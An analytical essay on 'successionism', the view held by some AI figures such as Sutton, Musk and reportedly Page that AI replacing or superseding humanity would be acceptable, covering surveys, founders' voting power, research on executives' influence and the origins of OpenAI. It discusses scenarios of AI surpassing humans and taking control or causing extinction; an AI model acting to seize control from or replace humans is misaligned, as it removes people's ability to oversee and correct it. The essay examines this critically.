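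He gave Price a different argument from the one in his abstract. His condition with Price was that the universe would be better without us, although he didn't say who would judge this or how. The abstract's only condition is that AI is inevitable, and inevitability is no reason for pride. Old age is inevitable too, and most people are glad to put it off. If successors of some sort were bound to come, we would still have good reason to care which sort, and to delay them until we knew.

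A defender can say that Sutton is mainly arguing about politics. He thinks the politics of AI resembles the politics of people, and that in both we should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and look for decentralised cooperation. On this reading, he is a liberal who wants to extend ordinary freedoms to a new kind of mind, and his remark to Price was an honest answer to an extreme hypothetical. I think this is partly right, because nothing he says suggests that he wants anyone to die. But he has also said that we should embrace succession, so this defence doesn't clear him of the charge.

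Richard Sutton's power is easier to assess than what he means. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he worked as a research scientist at Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's start-up. He has since co-founded another company, Oak Lab. The BetaKit article also reports that he had put the chance of something like artificial general intelligence at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the two researchers say they aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses.

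Neither company trains the leading models, so Sutton can't decide how carefully anyone tests the next one. He could become much more important if his research succeeds. He thinks the language models the big companies have bet on amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. If he is right about the missing part, a person who openly welcomes succession may be among the first to build it. For now he influences the field mostly through his ideas and students, and it is hard to say how many of the people who use his algorithms also accept his cosmology.

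### Musk's bootloader

Musk has compared humanity to a bootloader for twelve years, but his attitude to the idea seems to have changed. In 2014 he hoped it wasn't true, but said it was "unfortunately" increasingly probable. In April 2025 he repeated the prediction without expressing hope that it was wrong or calling it unfortunate. By October 2026 he was describing what would count as a great success for a bootloader. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presents the October post as a recasting of his old warning, but notes that he still talks about AI's risks.

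Mother Jones offers a "rough translation" in which humanity would fulfil its purpose by building an AI that "tramples us all on its way to colonizing the universe". The magazine added the trampling. It also asked xAI whether successionism was company policy and got no immediate reply, which proves little, since xAI might have ignored the question either way.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had reached a similar view earlier in 2026. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, he concludes that Musk "does not seem so concerned about whether humans survive" and will be satisfied so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. That would place Musk with Rees and Faggella, who also care about what the successor is like. But Mowshowitz begins by calling Musk an unreliable narrator who often says things that are plainly false. If so, any single remark, alarming or reassuring,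 is weak evidence of Musk's values.

Davis gives the most sympathetic reading in an essay published in March, before the latest post. She points out that a computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader, which becomes inactive once it has done its work. She also thinks that being a bootloader "is not necessarily bad", and compares bootloaders to the immigrants who came through Ellis Island for the sake of later generations.

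This is a decent defence against the charge of wanting people dead, but a weaker one against the charge of successionism, since Davis herself expects that any humans left in a world run by digital minds would rightly feel marginal. The immigrants also chose their sacrifice and made it for their own children, whereas Musk would be imposing one on eight billion other people.

Musk's longer interviews are more informative than his posts. In July he told The Economist that AI would probably exceed the combined intelligence of all humans within about five years, and that people might lose meaningful control within ten. He compared humans to chimpanzees and said it was "hard to imagine that the chimpanzee would be in charge", according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*. He put the chance that AI would contribute to human extinction at 10 to 20%. He concluded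 that nobody can realistically stop the technology, so it is better to build it and hope it goes well.

He said much the same in October to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, in an interview that the Chinese technology site Huxiu translated. He argued that no individual could halt the race, so he could either watch or take part, and by taking part he might be able to correct its course. He hopes to make AI safe by giving it a love of truth and a deep curiosity about the universe, so that it finds human civilisation too interesting to destroy. This seems weak to me, because biologists are curious about mice and still harm them in experiments.

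Musk answered the question more directly in an interview Tablet magazine released on 1 December. Asked whether it was a tragedy or a law of nature that humans might be a bootloader, he said that digital intelligence would outgrow biological intelligence millions of times over, but that he didn't think humans should leave the stage. This too comes from a Chinese translation on Huxiu, so his exact words may differ. He said his favourite future was the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which vastly superior AIs look after people and help them to flourish. He also harshly criticised "extinctionists" who think the planet would be better with nobody on it.

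Phoenix, a Chinese news site, adds that he refused to reduce humanity to a bootloader for engineering reasons, not sentimental ones. Nobody has yet shown that digital superintelligence is reliable, he argued, whereas people have long proved reliable on Earth, so civilisation should keep them as a backup. That argument would no longer hold once machines proved reliable, but it isn't his only reason, because the Culture novels describe people who live well despite no longer serving any purpose for the machines.

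The interviews suggest that Musk expects AIs to take over, accepts a serious risk that they will kill us, and hopes they will be kind. He doesn't want humanity to disappear, but he seems ready for humans to lose control. *Alignment and Succession* would class this as control successionism, in a much stronger form than the kind it found reasonable. The December interview came after two months of criticism, so it may be a clarification or a retreat. Either way, critics who quote only the October post leave out his fullest answer.

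### What the surveys asked

The best-known surveys of AI researchers, often cited in arguments about extinction, measure what researchers expect rather than what they would welcome. AI Impacts, a research group, has asked thousands of people who publish at the main AI conferences how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer in its 2023 survey was 5%. A researcher who gave that answer may be horrified by the prospect, resigned to it or excited by it.

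Successionists would be hard to identify from another of its questions, which asks respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI on humanity. The effects range from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of "extremely bad". A successionist could give the same answer as everyone else, because he can agree that extinction would be extremely bad for humanity and still think it would be good for the universe.

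In a survey of AI researchers in the UK, 3% said extinction worried them most. This figure doesn't measure how many would welcome succession, though sceptics can use it to argue that the field doesn't take the danger seriously. The other 97% must include people who think extinction is very unlikely, people who are more worried about fraud or unemployment, and any successionists in the sample.

A survey that asked AI developers about human replacement would have to distinguish between several attitudes. Someone might answer yes to "Would it be acceptable for AI to replace humanity?" because they want it, because they wouldn't mind it, or because they are thinking of uploaded human minds. It would be better to describe two futures, one in which humans live on and one in which conscious, happy AIs have replaced them, and ask which is better. A separate question could then ask whether the respondent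 would try to prevent the second. Someone who says the second future is better and that they would not try to prevent it is a successionist on any definition.

People might also lie, given what happened to Druggan. Survey researchers can use a list experiment to get around this. They show half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus the embarrassing one, and ask only how many each person agrees with. If the first group agrees with 2.00 on average and the second with 2.08, about 8% hold the embarrassing view, and no individual has admitted to it. But the method is very imprecise when the view is rare. If the answers have a standard deviation of about 1, then with 1,000 people in each group the margin of error is roughly 9 percentage points, so a result of 8% would be compatible with nobody holding the view. Getting the margin down to 2 points would take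 nearly 40,000 respondents. For a view this unusual, a direct question in a properly anonymous survey by a trusted pollster would probably work better.

### Guesses from inside the field

Without such figures, people rely on insiders' impressions. Price asked Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft but does not speak for it. Lanier had mentioned in The New Yorker a "crazy" idea he kept hearing at AI conferences, that people who have children become too committed to the human species. He told Price that such talk was common at dinners and parties among AI researchers, and that some researchers felt a "mind virus" makes people favour humans when we ought to get out of the way. He thought "the number of people who hold that belief is small", but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence".

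A small group can supply much of the conversation. If 5% of AI researchers hold a view, a dinner for 20 of them will include at least one believer about 64% of the time, and one shocking opinion can easily become what everyone remembers about the evening. Some of the talk will also come from people who are trying out an idea or who enjoy appalling the guests. Lanier's impression is therefore good evidence that the view circulates, but little evidence of how many people sincerely hold it. He didn't name those in stations of great influence, so nobody can check that part.

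Andrew Critch's estimates, which Hendrycks cited, are more precise. They put the share of AI professionals who are comfortable with human extinction between 10% and 15%, depending on how much two groups overlap (those who expect AIs to be morally superior and those who expect them to be fitter to survive). If he is right, a company with 2,000 technical staff would employ 200 to 300 such people. If Lanier's "small" means 1%, the same company would employ 20.

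Critch's and Lanier's figures may not conflict. Critch counts people who are comfortable with extinction, including those who merely wouldn't mind it, whereas Lanier was talking about people who think humans should get out of the way, which ought to be a smaller group. But one person's acquaintances are a poor guide to a profession spread across several countries and hundreds of employers. Someone who works on AI risk will also hear more about extinction than most people do, and from colleagues who have thought about it unusually hard. I wouldn't put much weight on either figure, beyond the agreement that such people exist and are a minority.

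### Founders' votes

Even an exact count of AI developers who welcome replacement would mislead if we treated them all as equally dangerous, because at some companies one or two people can outvote everyone else. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta have both issued a class of shares that carry ten votes each, while their ordinary voting shares carry one. The founders hold most of the ten-vote shares. If a founder owns a fraction f of a company's shares, all of them ten-vote shares, and everyone else has ordinary shares, he has 10f / (10f + 1 − f) of the votes. This is a majority once f is above one eleventh, or about 9%.

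Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta but holds about 60% of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a little over half of the votes at Alphabet. xAI is now part of SpaceX, where Elon Musk has held a large majority of the votes for years. SpaceX has since sold shares to the public, but outside investors who dislike his views can do little except sell their shares.

Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has no such protection. The company's directors dismissed him in November 2023, then took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Numbers mattered in that case because hundreds of employees acted together. A few dozen successionists could not do the same without persuading their colleagues, most of whom want to survive.

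If Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Musk were a random sample of AI developers and Critch's 10% applied to them, the chance that at least one was comfortable with human extinction would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If the true share were 3%, the chance would still be about 11%. Founders aren't a random sample, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, a view can be rare among developers and have a fair chance of being held by someone who controls a frontier company, so rarity alone doesn't settle whether the risk is real.

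We don't have to rely on such odds, because these people are among the most quoted in the world. Zuckerberg has mostly complained that fear of AI is overblown, which doesn't suggest that he wants to be replaced by it. The charge would be most serious against Page, if the accounts of his private remarks are accurate. Musk says that he expects to lose control and wants people to survive. The worry about successionists in charge of frontier companies therefore depends largely on what Page and Musk think, and much of the evidence about Page comes from Musk, who has been his rival for a decade.

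Votes also give shareholders only indirect control over AI development. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive, but they don't approve training runs. Page gave up running Alphabet in 2019, so to act on any such belief he would have to pressure the managers or, with Brin's help, replace them, and people would notice. Musk runs his own company and can give the order himself. His ambiguous posts therefore matter more than Page's reported opinions, and both matter more than anything an ordinary employee writes on X.

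Public statements overrepresent professors, podcasters and junior staff and underrepresent people who control budgets, because openness is easiest for those with little to lose. Sutton and Faggella, who say openly that they would welcome a successor, have no authority over a frontier model, and Druggan lost his job at a company that builds such models. Public statements therefore don't show that successionists run the industry, or that they are harmless eccentrics.

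Neither method covers the people in between. At each company some number of managers, probably dozens, decide how much computing power the safety researchers get, which warnings reach the chief executive and when a model is ready. Shareholders don't elect these managers, and reporters seldom quote them. The researcher who told Samuel that he was okay with humanity's disappearance may have been one of them, or he may have cleaned data. Readers don't know his job, which they would most need to know to judge how much his opinion matters.

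## What research on executives shows about belief and company conduct

A successionist's job matters only if people in that job can act on their beliefs. Management researchers have argued for more than fifty years about whether even chief executives can. They mostly study large American companies, and nobody collected their data to support a side in the AI debate.

### How much room executives have

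Modern work on the question usually starts from upper echelons theory. Hambrick and Mason (1984), in *Upper Echelons*, proposed that managers' backgrounds partly predict what their organisations do and how well they perform. Hambrick's *Upper echelons theory* (2007) explains that this is because executives' experiences, values and personalities influence how they interpret a situation, and therefore how they respond.

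If that is right, a belief can affect a company without anybody pursuing a hidden plan. For example, a chief executive who dreads human extinction and one who could accept it might interpret ambiguous results from Anthropic's tests of biological knowledge differently, and both would think they were following the evidence.

Other scholars thought executives' beliefs mattered little, because shortages of money, outside expectations and inertia keep companies on course whoever is in charge. In 1987 Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein offered a compromise based on managerial discretion, the latitude an executive has to act. It depends on the industry, the organisation and the executive's own character. The head of a water company with regulated prices has little discretion, so we could predict most of what the company does without knowing who runs it.

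Outsiders can judge fairly reliably how much discretion executives have. In *Assessing Managerial Discretion Across Industries*, Hambrick and Abrahamson (1995) had a panel of academics rate how much latitude various industries allow, and a panel of security analysts largely agreed with the ratings. Discretion also differs between countries, and Hambrick and a colleague found that executives had the most in the United States out of 15 countries they compared.

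But executives who have room to act may not use it. *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?* (Quigley, Chirico and Baù, 2021) quotes Hambrick and Finkelstein's warning that discretion "allows change and variations but does not ensure it". For example, a founder who could do almost anything may still copy his rivals.

### Following managers from job to job

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tested whether executives keep a personal style when they change employers. If the same person has always run a company that borrows heavily, nobody can tell whether he is the cause. The study therefore included only executives who had held top jobs in at least two firms, for at least three years in each. It found slightly over 500 such executives, in about 600 firms, in American records from 1969 to 1999.

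They treated each policy, such as how much a firm borrowed in a given year, as a sum:

policy = year + firm + circumstances + manager + unexplained remainder

The year term accounts for whatever affected every firm at once, and the firm term accounts for whatever was always true of that firm. The analysis also controls for the firm's circumstances, such as its size and cash flow at the time. If adding the manager term explains more of the variation in firms' behavior, the firms probably behaved differently when that person was there.

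On average, accounting for individual managers explained a little over four percentage points more of the variation. The gain was about two points for debt and 11 for the number of companies a firm bought. Individual managers differed widely. Firms in the sample made about 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager at the 25th percentile was associated with 0.49 fewer than expected, and one at the 75th percentile with 0.44 more.

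Bertrand and Schoar did not claim that the managers caused these differences, because boards don't hire at random. A board that wants to buy other companies may hire someone known for buying companies. They checked whether the changes had begun before the manager came by treating each manager as if he had joined his second firm three years early. The effect almost disappeared, so policies changed after the manager arrived. But we would also expect this if the board had hired him to change them.

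Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, separated the executive's wishes from the board's by examining cases where a chief executive died or fell seriously ill, because the board did not choose the timing. If personal style drives policy, policy should change unusually sharply under the successor. In an earlier version of the study, covering 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007 and summarised in their *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), they found no significant unusual change in growth, investment, debt or profit after such departures.

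They did find unusually large changes after other departures, especially where the board probably had more candidates to choose from. They took this to mean that executives do change companies, but in ways the board expects when it hires them. The test may understate how much a leader matters, though, because a board that loses a chief executive it liked will probably look for someone similar, who would change little.

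Bertrand and Schoar's figures have also held up badly. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, repeated the analysis and mostly got weaker results. They then assigned managers at random to firms where they had never worked, and the results were generally as strong as those from the managers' actual firms. The method is therefore weak evidence about the styles of real managers. Jarosiewicz and Ross allow that managers may have styles too complicated to show up in financial accounts.

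### Whether the effect is luck

Other researchers study profits rather than policies. They use a method called variance decomposition to estimate how much of the variation in a measure such as return on assets (a firm's net income divided by everything it owns) is associated with the year, the industry, the firm and the chief executive, using data on many firms over many years. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) applied this method to American companies from 1990 to 2009. The year accounted for 2.3% of the variation, the industry for 1.8%, the firm for 18.1% and the chief executive for 22.9%, with the rest unexplained.

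Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, objected that the method credits chief executives with the effects of chance. If a company's profits depended only on a yearly roll of a die, one chief executive's five rolls would probably average more than the next one's, and a researcher would record a difference between them. Fitza kept the real firms and executives but replaced the profits with random numbers. Chief executives appeared to explain 17.7% of the variation in the real profits and, on average, 13.3% in the random ones. He concluded that he could clearly distinguish from chance a chief executive effect of only 3.9 to 5.0%.

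Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the exercise with a similar sample and showed that most of Fitza's 13.3% comes from the number of labels in the calculation. Adding any label, even a meaningless one, makes the calculation fit the data slightly better. In pure noise, each label explains on average about one observation's share of the total variation. Their sample had 20,348 yearly results, 1,399 firms and 3,627 chief executives, so naming the executives as well as the firms added 2,228 labels. That is about 11% of the number of yearly results, which matches the effect they found in random data.

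Statisticians have a standard correction for this, and Quigley and Graffin also used a multilevel model, which estimates how widely chief executives differ as a group instead of fitting a separate number to each. The shares that the various calculations attribute to chief executives are:

| Calculation | Real profits | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza, usual method | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, usual method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
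| Quigley and Graffin, corrected for the number of labels | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Fitza subtracts too much because his random numbers were all noise. Only about half of the variation in real profits is unexplained, so meaningless labels have less noise to fit in real data.

But Quigley and Graffin conceded that they had not dealt with luck that lasts as long as a chief executive's time in the job. Someone may take over as a product developed under the previous boss starts to sell, or inherit a lawsuit over decisions made years before. They thought such luck would cancel out over many people, because it hides some executives' talent as often as it exaggerates others'. That would be true of an average, but their method measures spread, and luck unrelated to talent widens the spread. If real differences between executives have a variance of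 9 and lasting luck adds a variance of 4, researchers will measure 13 and credit all of it to the executives.

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, similarly argued that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leadership is "almost indistinguishable" from luck whichever method researchers use. Quigley and Graffin were right about the arithmetic of labels, but that doesn't answer his objection. Published estimates of the effect range from almost nothing to about a third. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, got the highest figure by applying a newer technique to 33,996 yearly results, and they found smaller effects in larger firms.

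Even an exact figure would be of little use for judging AI safety, because all these studies measure profit. A chief executive who cut every precaution would look excellent in the data until a disaster happened, while one who paid for precautions that prevented a disaster would look mediocre.

Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle used variance decomposition to compare 2,687 chief executives with 11,501 other members of top management teams from 2004 to 2017. They found that the other managers mattered, but less than the chief executive. Luck could inflate both estimated effects. Still, the comparison is some reason to care about the senior people around Altman or Amodei, whose views outsiders know even less about.

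### Politics and corporate responsibility

Few researchers have measured what executives believe and then looked at what their companies do. They know most about executives' political beliefs, partly because American political donations are public. *Political Ideologies of CEOs* (Chin, Hambrick and Treviño, 2013) compared how much companies led by liberal and conservative chief executives, in the American sense, did in corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary spending on the environment, staff or local communities.

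Liberal chief executives supported such spending more or less regardless of the company's results. Conservatives cut it back when results were poor, and the article calls them "fair weather supporters" in a passage that Social Science Space (2013) reprints. Chin and colleagues also found that a chief executive's politics correlated with how the company's political action committee, which gives money to candidates, divided its donations.

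This is close to the test a sceptic should apply to an AI company. If executives cared only about profit, they would all be expected to cut optional spending when money is short, and the liberal ones didn't. But the programmes they kept up were fairly modest. An AI company that delays a frontier model gives up far more, so the study doesn't show that executives would still act on their convictions in that case.

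*The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* (2019), a study of 751 American chief executives, again linked liberal politics to more responsible conduct and less irresponsible conduct. Other studies have found no such link. In *Sustainable by Ideology*, Heubeck (2025) still called the role of chief executives' politics in companies' environmental, social and governance performance "underexplored".

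Employees may matter as well. In *Red, blue, and purple firms*, Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick used political donations by the staff of Fortune 500 companies to estimate how liberal each workforce was, and found that this too predicted advances in social responsibility. The link seemed stronger in firms that depend heavily on skilled people. AI companies are among the firms that depend on them most, and OpenAI's staff got Altman his job back by threatening to leave. Liberal chief executives often have liberal staff, so some of the effect that researchers attribute to the chief executive may come from the employees.

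Conviction is also hard to separate from profit. People tend to find practical reasons for what they already value, so a liberal executive may sincerely expect a recycling programme to pay for itself. Similarly, a chief executive who would not mind being replaced by AI might sincerely judge that a safety delay was bad business. He wouldn't know whether he had acted on principle or for profit, so asking him would not help.

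### What carries over to frontier companies

Frontier companies seem to give their leaders wide discretion, because their products change every few months, most of the companies are American, and few laws govern what they build. Ownership also matters. Quigley, Chirico and Baù compared 1,501 private Swedish firms with 178 listed ones between 1997 and 2013, all with at least 250 employees. Chief executives accounted for 23.8% of the variation in return on assets at the private firms and 16.6% at the listed ones. Among firms matched by industry, size and profitability, the gap was wider, at 27.6% against 16.4%.

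The research suggests that analysts, regulators and quarterly targets limit what the head of a listed company can do. On the other hand, a private firm often has one or two owners who can quickly overrule a hired manager. Lasting luck could explain some of the gap between private and listed firms, for example if private firms depend more on a single contract. If the pattern holds in America, Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 may have slightly reduced Amodei's freedom to act. A founder who has sold shares to the public but kept most of the votes fits neither group, because he has public shareholders who cannot outvote him.

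Fee and colleagues found that executives change companies mainly in ways their boards expect. This finding applies least to founders whose boards can't easily replace them, and better to companies with a hired chief executive and independent directors. At those companies, a successionist could probably change the company's direction only if the directors wanted the change or failed to notice it, so it matters who appoints the directors.

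Close rivals mostly limit a leader's freedom to be cautious, because a company in the race model falls behind by taking too much care. Competition would therefore soon constrain a chief executive who put protecting humanity above everything else, while one who didn't care would have more freedom to act on his view. Customers and lawsuits do punish recklessness, as they did with OpenAI in 2026, but only for harm that people can see and survive.

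None of the researchers discussed here measured a belief about humanity's future. Political views suit this kind of study because they are common, public and varied, so a researcher can compare hundreds of liberals with hundreds of conservatives. Successionists are probably few and have good reason to keep quiet. The average effect of chief executives across thousands of companies also doesn't settle how much one unusual executive could do, because it could be small even if a handful had changed their companies completely.

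The usual methods would also leave out most of the people in question. Bertrand and Schoar could study only managers who changed firms, and Quigley and Graffin dropped every firm that had only one chief executive during the period studied. Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg have each run their AI companies from the start, so researchers can't isolate their effect by comparing them with predecessors. The best available evidence is the history of particular decisions, especially those where an AI company's leader wanted one thing and its investors or rivals pushed for another.

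## AI companies whose leaders' convictions changed strategy

Founders tend to give noble reasons for decisions that could also make them rich, so their own explanations are a poor guide to whether they acted from conviction. It is fairer to ask the same five questions about every case. What did the leader say before he had anything to gain by it? What did he decide? What did he gain or lose by the decision? How could a desire for money alone explain it? What would probably have happened without him?

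Critics of successionism most often name Larry Page of Google. Three other cases are also relevant: OpenAI, which Elon Musk says exists because of Page; Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI; and the investors who funded accelerationist ideas. Leaders' convictions almost certainly changed what happened at Anthropic, and probably at OpenAI. But there is no good evidence in any of the four cases that a wish to see machines replace humanity changed a decision.

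### The quarrel between Page and Musk

In April 2026, Elon Musk testified in a federal court in Oakland, where he was suing OpenAI and Sam Altman for turning a charity into a business. He said he had asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", The Indian Express reported. Musk said he called the answer insane and Page called him a "speciesist", which he told the jury was the reason OpenAI exists.

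If Page said this and meant it, he was a successionist who set almost no conditions on AI replacing humans, and he was running one of the strongest AI companies in the world. But Musk was recalling a conversation from nearly eleven years earlier, and he owns a company that competes with Google. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) also calls the story "oft-told", and people tend to remember the sharpest version of a story they tell often.

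Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to reduce the dangers of advanced technology, heard Larry Page and Elon Musk argue about AI at a party that Musk and his wife gave in the Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) recalls that the debate lasted into the small hours. Page saw digital life as a "natural and desirable next step" in the history of the universe, and he thought things would almost certainly go well if people gave digital minds their freedom instead of trying to stop or enslave them. He believed that life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form, and he worried that paranoia about AI would delay this or lead to a military takeover of the technology. At times he accused Musk of being "specieist", meaning that Musk looked down on some forms of life because they were made of silicon.

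Tegmark, who published his account years before the lawsuit, confirms the insult but does not report the remark about extinction. In his version, Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about, which suggests Page was claiming it wouldn't. Musk's testimony partly supports this, because he also told the court that Page had predicted a utopia (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). A prediction that AI will turn out well may be foolish, but it is different from a belief that our extinction would be fine. The argument went on for hours, so Page may have expressed both.

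According to Tegmark's book, Page said over dinner that evening that the question of whether machines would necessarily be conscious was a red herring. This counts against him, because Rees and Faggella would hand the future only to a successor that has experiences. A person who wants digital life to fill the galaxy and doesn't care whether it can feel anything has dropped the condition that makes their position defensible. Page may only have meant that consciousness has no bearing on how dangerous a machine is, which is a respectable view.

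Almost everything the public knows about Page's opinion comes from other people, and their accounts become more definite with retelling. An article in Tech Policy Press says Page "contends" that digital life is the natural and desirable next step, and puts Tegmark's summary in quotation marks. A reader could easily mistake this bystander's paraphrase, written two years after a late-night argument, for Page's own words. Page was not a party to Musk's lawsuit, so no lawyer in the courtroom had a reason to defend him. Gold, Delouya and Maruf note in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* that CNN asked Google for comment on the testimony, but a press office would be a poor substitute for Page himself.

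### Why OpenAI began

Altman and Musk were discussing OpenAI before the party in Napa. On 25 May 2015, nearly eight weeks before the party, Altman emailed Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan for a lab that would build the first general AI, with a foundation to own the technology, and Musk answered "Agree on all". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains these messages.

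Business Insider, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), places the quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday party. Musk's version still doesn't fit the timeline, because he turned 44 four days after agreeing to Altman's plan. Musk and Page were friends, so they may have had the same argument before, and that may have made Musk receptive to Altman's email. But nobody mentions Page or his opinion of digital life in the collected emails from 2015.

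The emails do show another conviction, a fear that one company or one man would control the technology. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, the AI lab Google had bought, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever shared the worry and later applied it to Musk himself. In a message also in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, they told him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" of the kind he feared from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, so it was "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator".

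Musk seems to have feared both AI itself and a human dictator who controlled it. He had worried in public about digital superintelligence since at least 2014, before he could gain anything from OpenAI, and he told the jury that AI "could also kill us all". But a person can fear a dictator with powerful AI without worrying much about AI itself, and the founding emails deal far more with who would control AI than with whether humanity would survive it.

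Some people gave up money to act on these fears. OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit, so its donors got no shares. Musk gave about $38 million between then and May 2017 (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*). That was a small part of the $1 billion he had told his colleagues to announce, and he had promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. OpenAI's lawyer emphasized the shortfall at the trial, according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself 'a fool' on the stand*. Some staff also gave up pay. In February 2016, a researcher who earned $800,000 a year at Facebook was close to accepting an offer from OpenAI, where the standard terms were a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus.

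On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined, and OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 the next day. So the employees' convictions let OpenAI pay them less than Facebook did, but it still had to respond to competition for its staff.

The emails give some support to the cynical view that the ideals were mainly a way to hire people. Musk wrote of the launch announcement that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI could stop publishing its science as AI got closer, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". Ten years later Musk testified that the "open" in OpenAI stood for open source and that he had wanted an open-source nonprofit as a counterpoint to Google.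 He probably did want that, but he had also agreed in private that the openness would be temporary.

OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt gave the jury a harsher explanation. According to Mint, he said that Musk had never cared about AI safety, then added, "What he cared about was Elon Musk on top." Musk admitted that he had at first sought a majority stake and four of the seven board seats, though he said his share would have shrunk as others invested. OpenAI (2024) has published messages in which an aide reports that Musk would not go below 50 to 60% of the shares. It adds that he set up a for-profit company for the purpose in September 2017 and declared in January 2018 that OpenAI would fail unless it merged with Tesla. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk also wanted control to pass to his children when he died. If that is true, Musk, who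 now calls humanity a bootloader, was planning in 2017 for human heirs to control OpenAI.

OpenAI chose which messages to publish, and it was defending itself against a claim for more than $150 billion, but Musk's demand for control still seems well established. That demand is weak evidence of his motive, because he could have wanted control of the most important technology in the world out of ambition, or because he thought it might kill everyone and trusted nobody else with it. His donations are more informative. He funded the nonprofit even though he had suggested in November 2015 that an ordinary company beside a nonprofit would probably be better. Somebody who cared only about wealth or power would hardly have begun with a charity he couldn't own, so his fears probably explain some of that decision.

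Commercial pressure explains more of what came next. Early in 2017 the founders realised that they would need billions of dollars for computing. In July Sutskever proposed going from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Together, those costs were nearly half of everything Musk gave. The founders then all agreed to create a for-profit arm but fell out over who would run it.

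On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for his lawsuit against OpenAI, and they never ruled on the merits, as Fortune (2026) reports. Their verdict was only advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. Musk has said that he will appeal. Neither the verdict nor the three weeks of testimony proves whether his concern for humanity was sincere.

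Some form of OpenAI would probably have existed without Musk. Altman proposed it, and he and Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion, because he thought the smaller figure would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, according to Fortune (2024). He also says that he recruited Sutskever, whom Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin had repeatedly tried to keep at Google, and that Page never spoke to him again. If so, their friendship ended over Sutskever's hiring rather than their earlier argument about the fate of humanity.

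Even by Musk's account, Page's successionism influenced OpenAI only by provoking Musk, who hated it. That is a real effect on the industry, and a large one if Musk is right, but it is the reverse of what the critics fear. To support that fear, they need a case in which a successionist made the decision.

### Google under Page

Page ran Google from 2011 to 2015, then its parent company, Alphabet, until 2019. The obvious decision to examine is Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, whose founders openly wanted to build general AI. Tom's Hardware suggests that DeepMind's success was probably one of the main reasons for OpenAI's founding. Tegmark heard Page defend digital life in July 2015, after the purchase, so his account can't show what Page believed when he approved the deal.

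Google's purchase of DeepMind is easy to explain without Page's beliefs about the cosmos. DeepMind employed some of the best researchers in a field that was about to improve search, translation, advertising and photo software, and Facebook reportedly wanted to buy it too. Page would have had good reason to make an offer even if he had cared only about his shareholders. If he had refused out of concern for humanity, DeepMind would probably have found another rich owner.

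DeepMind's founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale to Google, which agreed but never published a list of members. The episode is poor evidence either way on whether the convictions of Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, affected its strategy. Page thought digital minds should be free, so he may not have wanted a strong board to restrain them. But large companies often promise oversight to close a deal and then lose interest, whatever their chief executives believe about AI, and Google gave up little by agreeing to the board or by keeping it weak.

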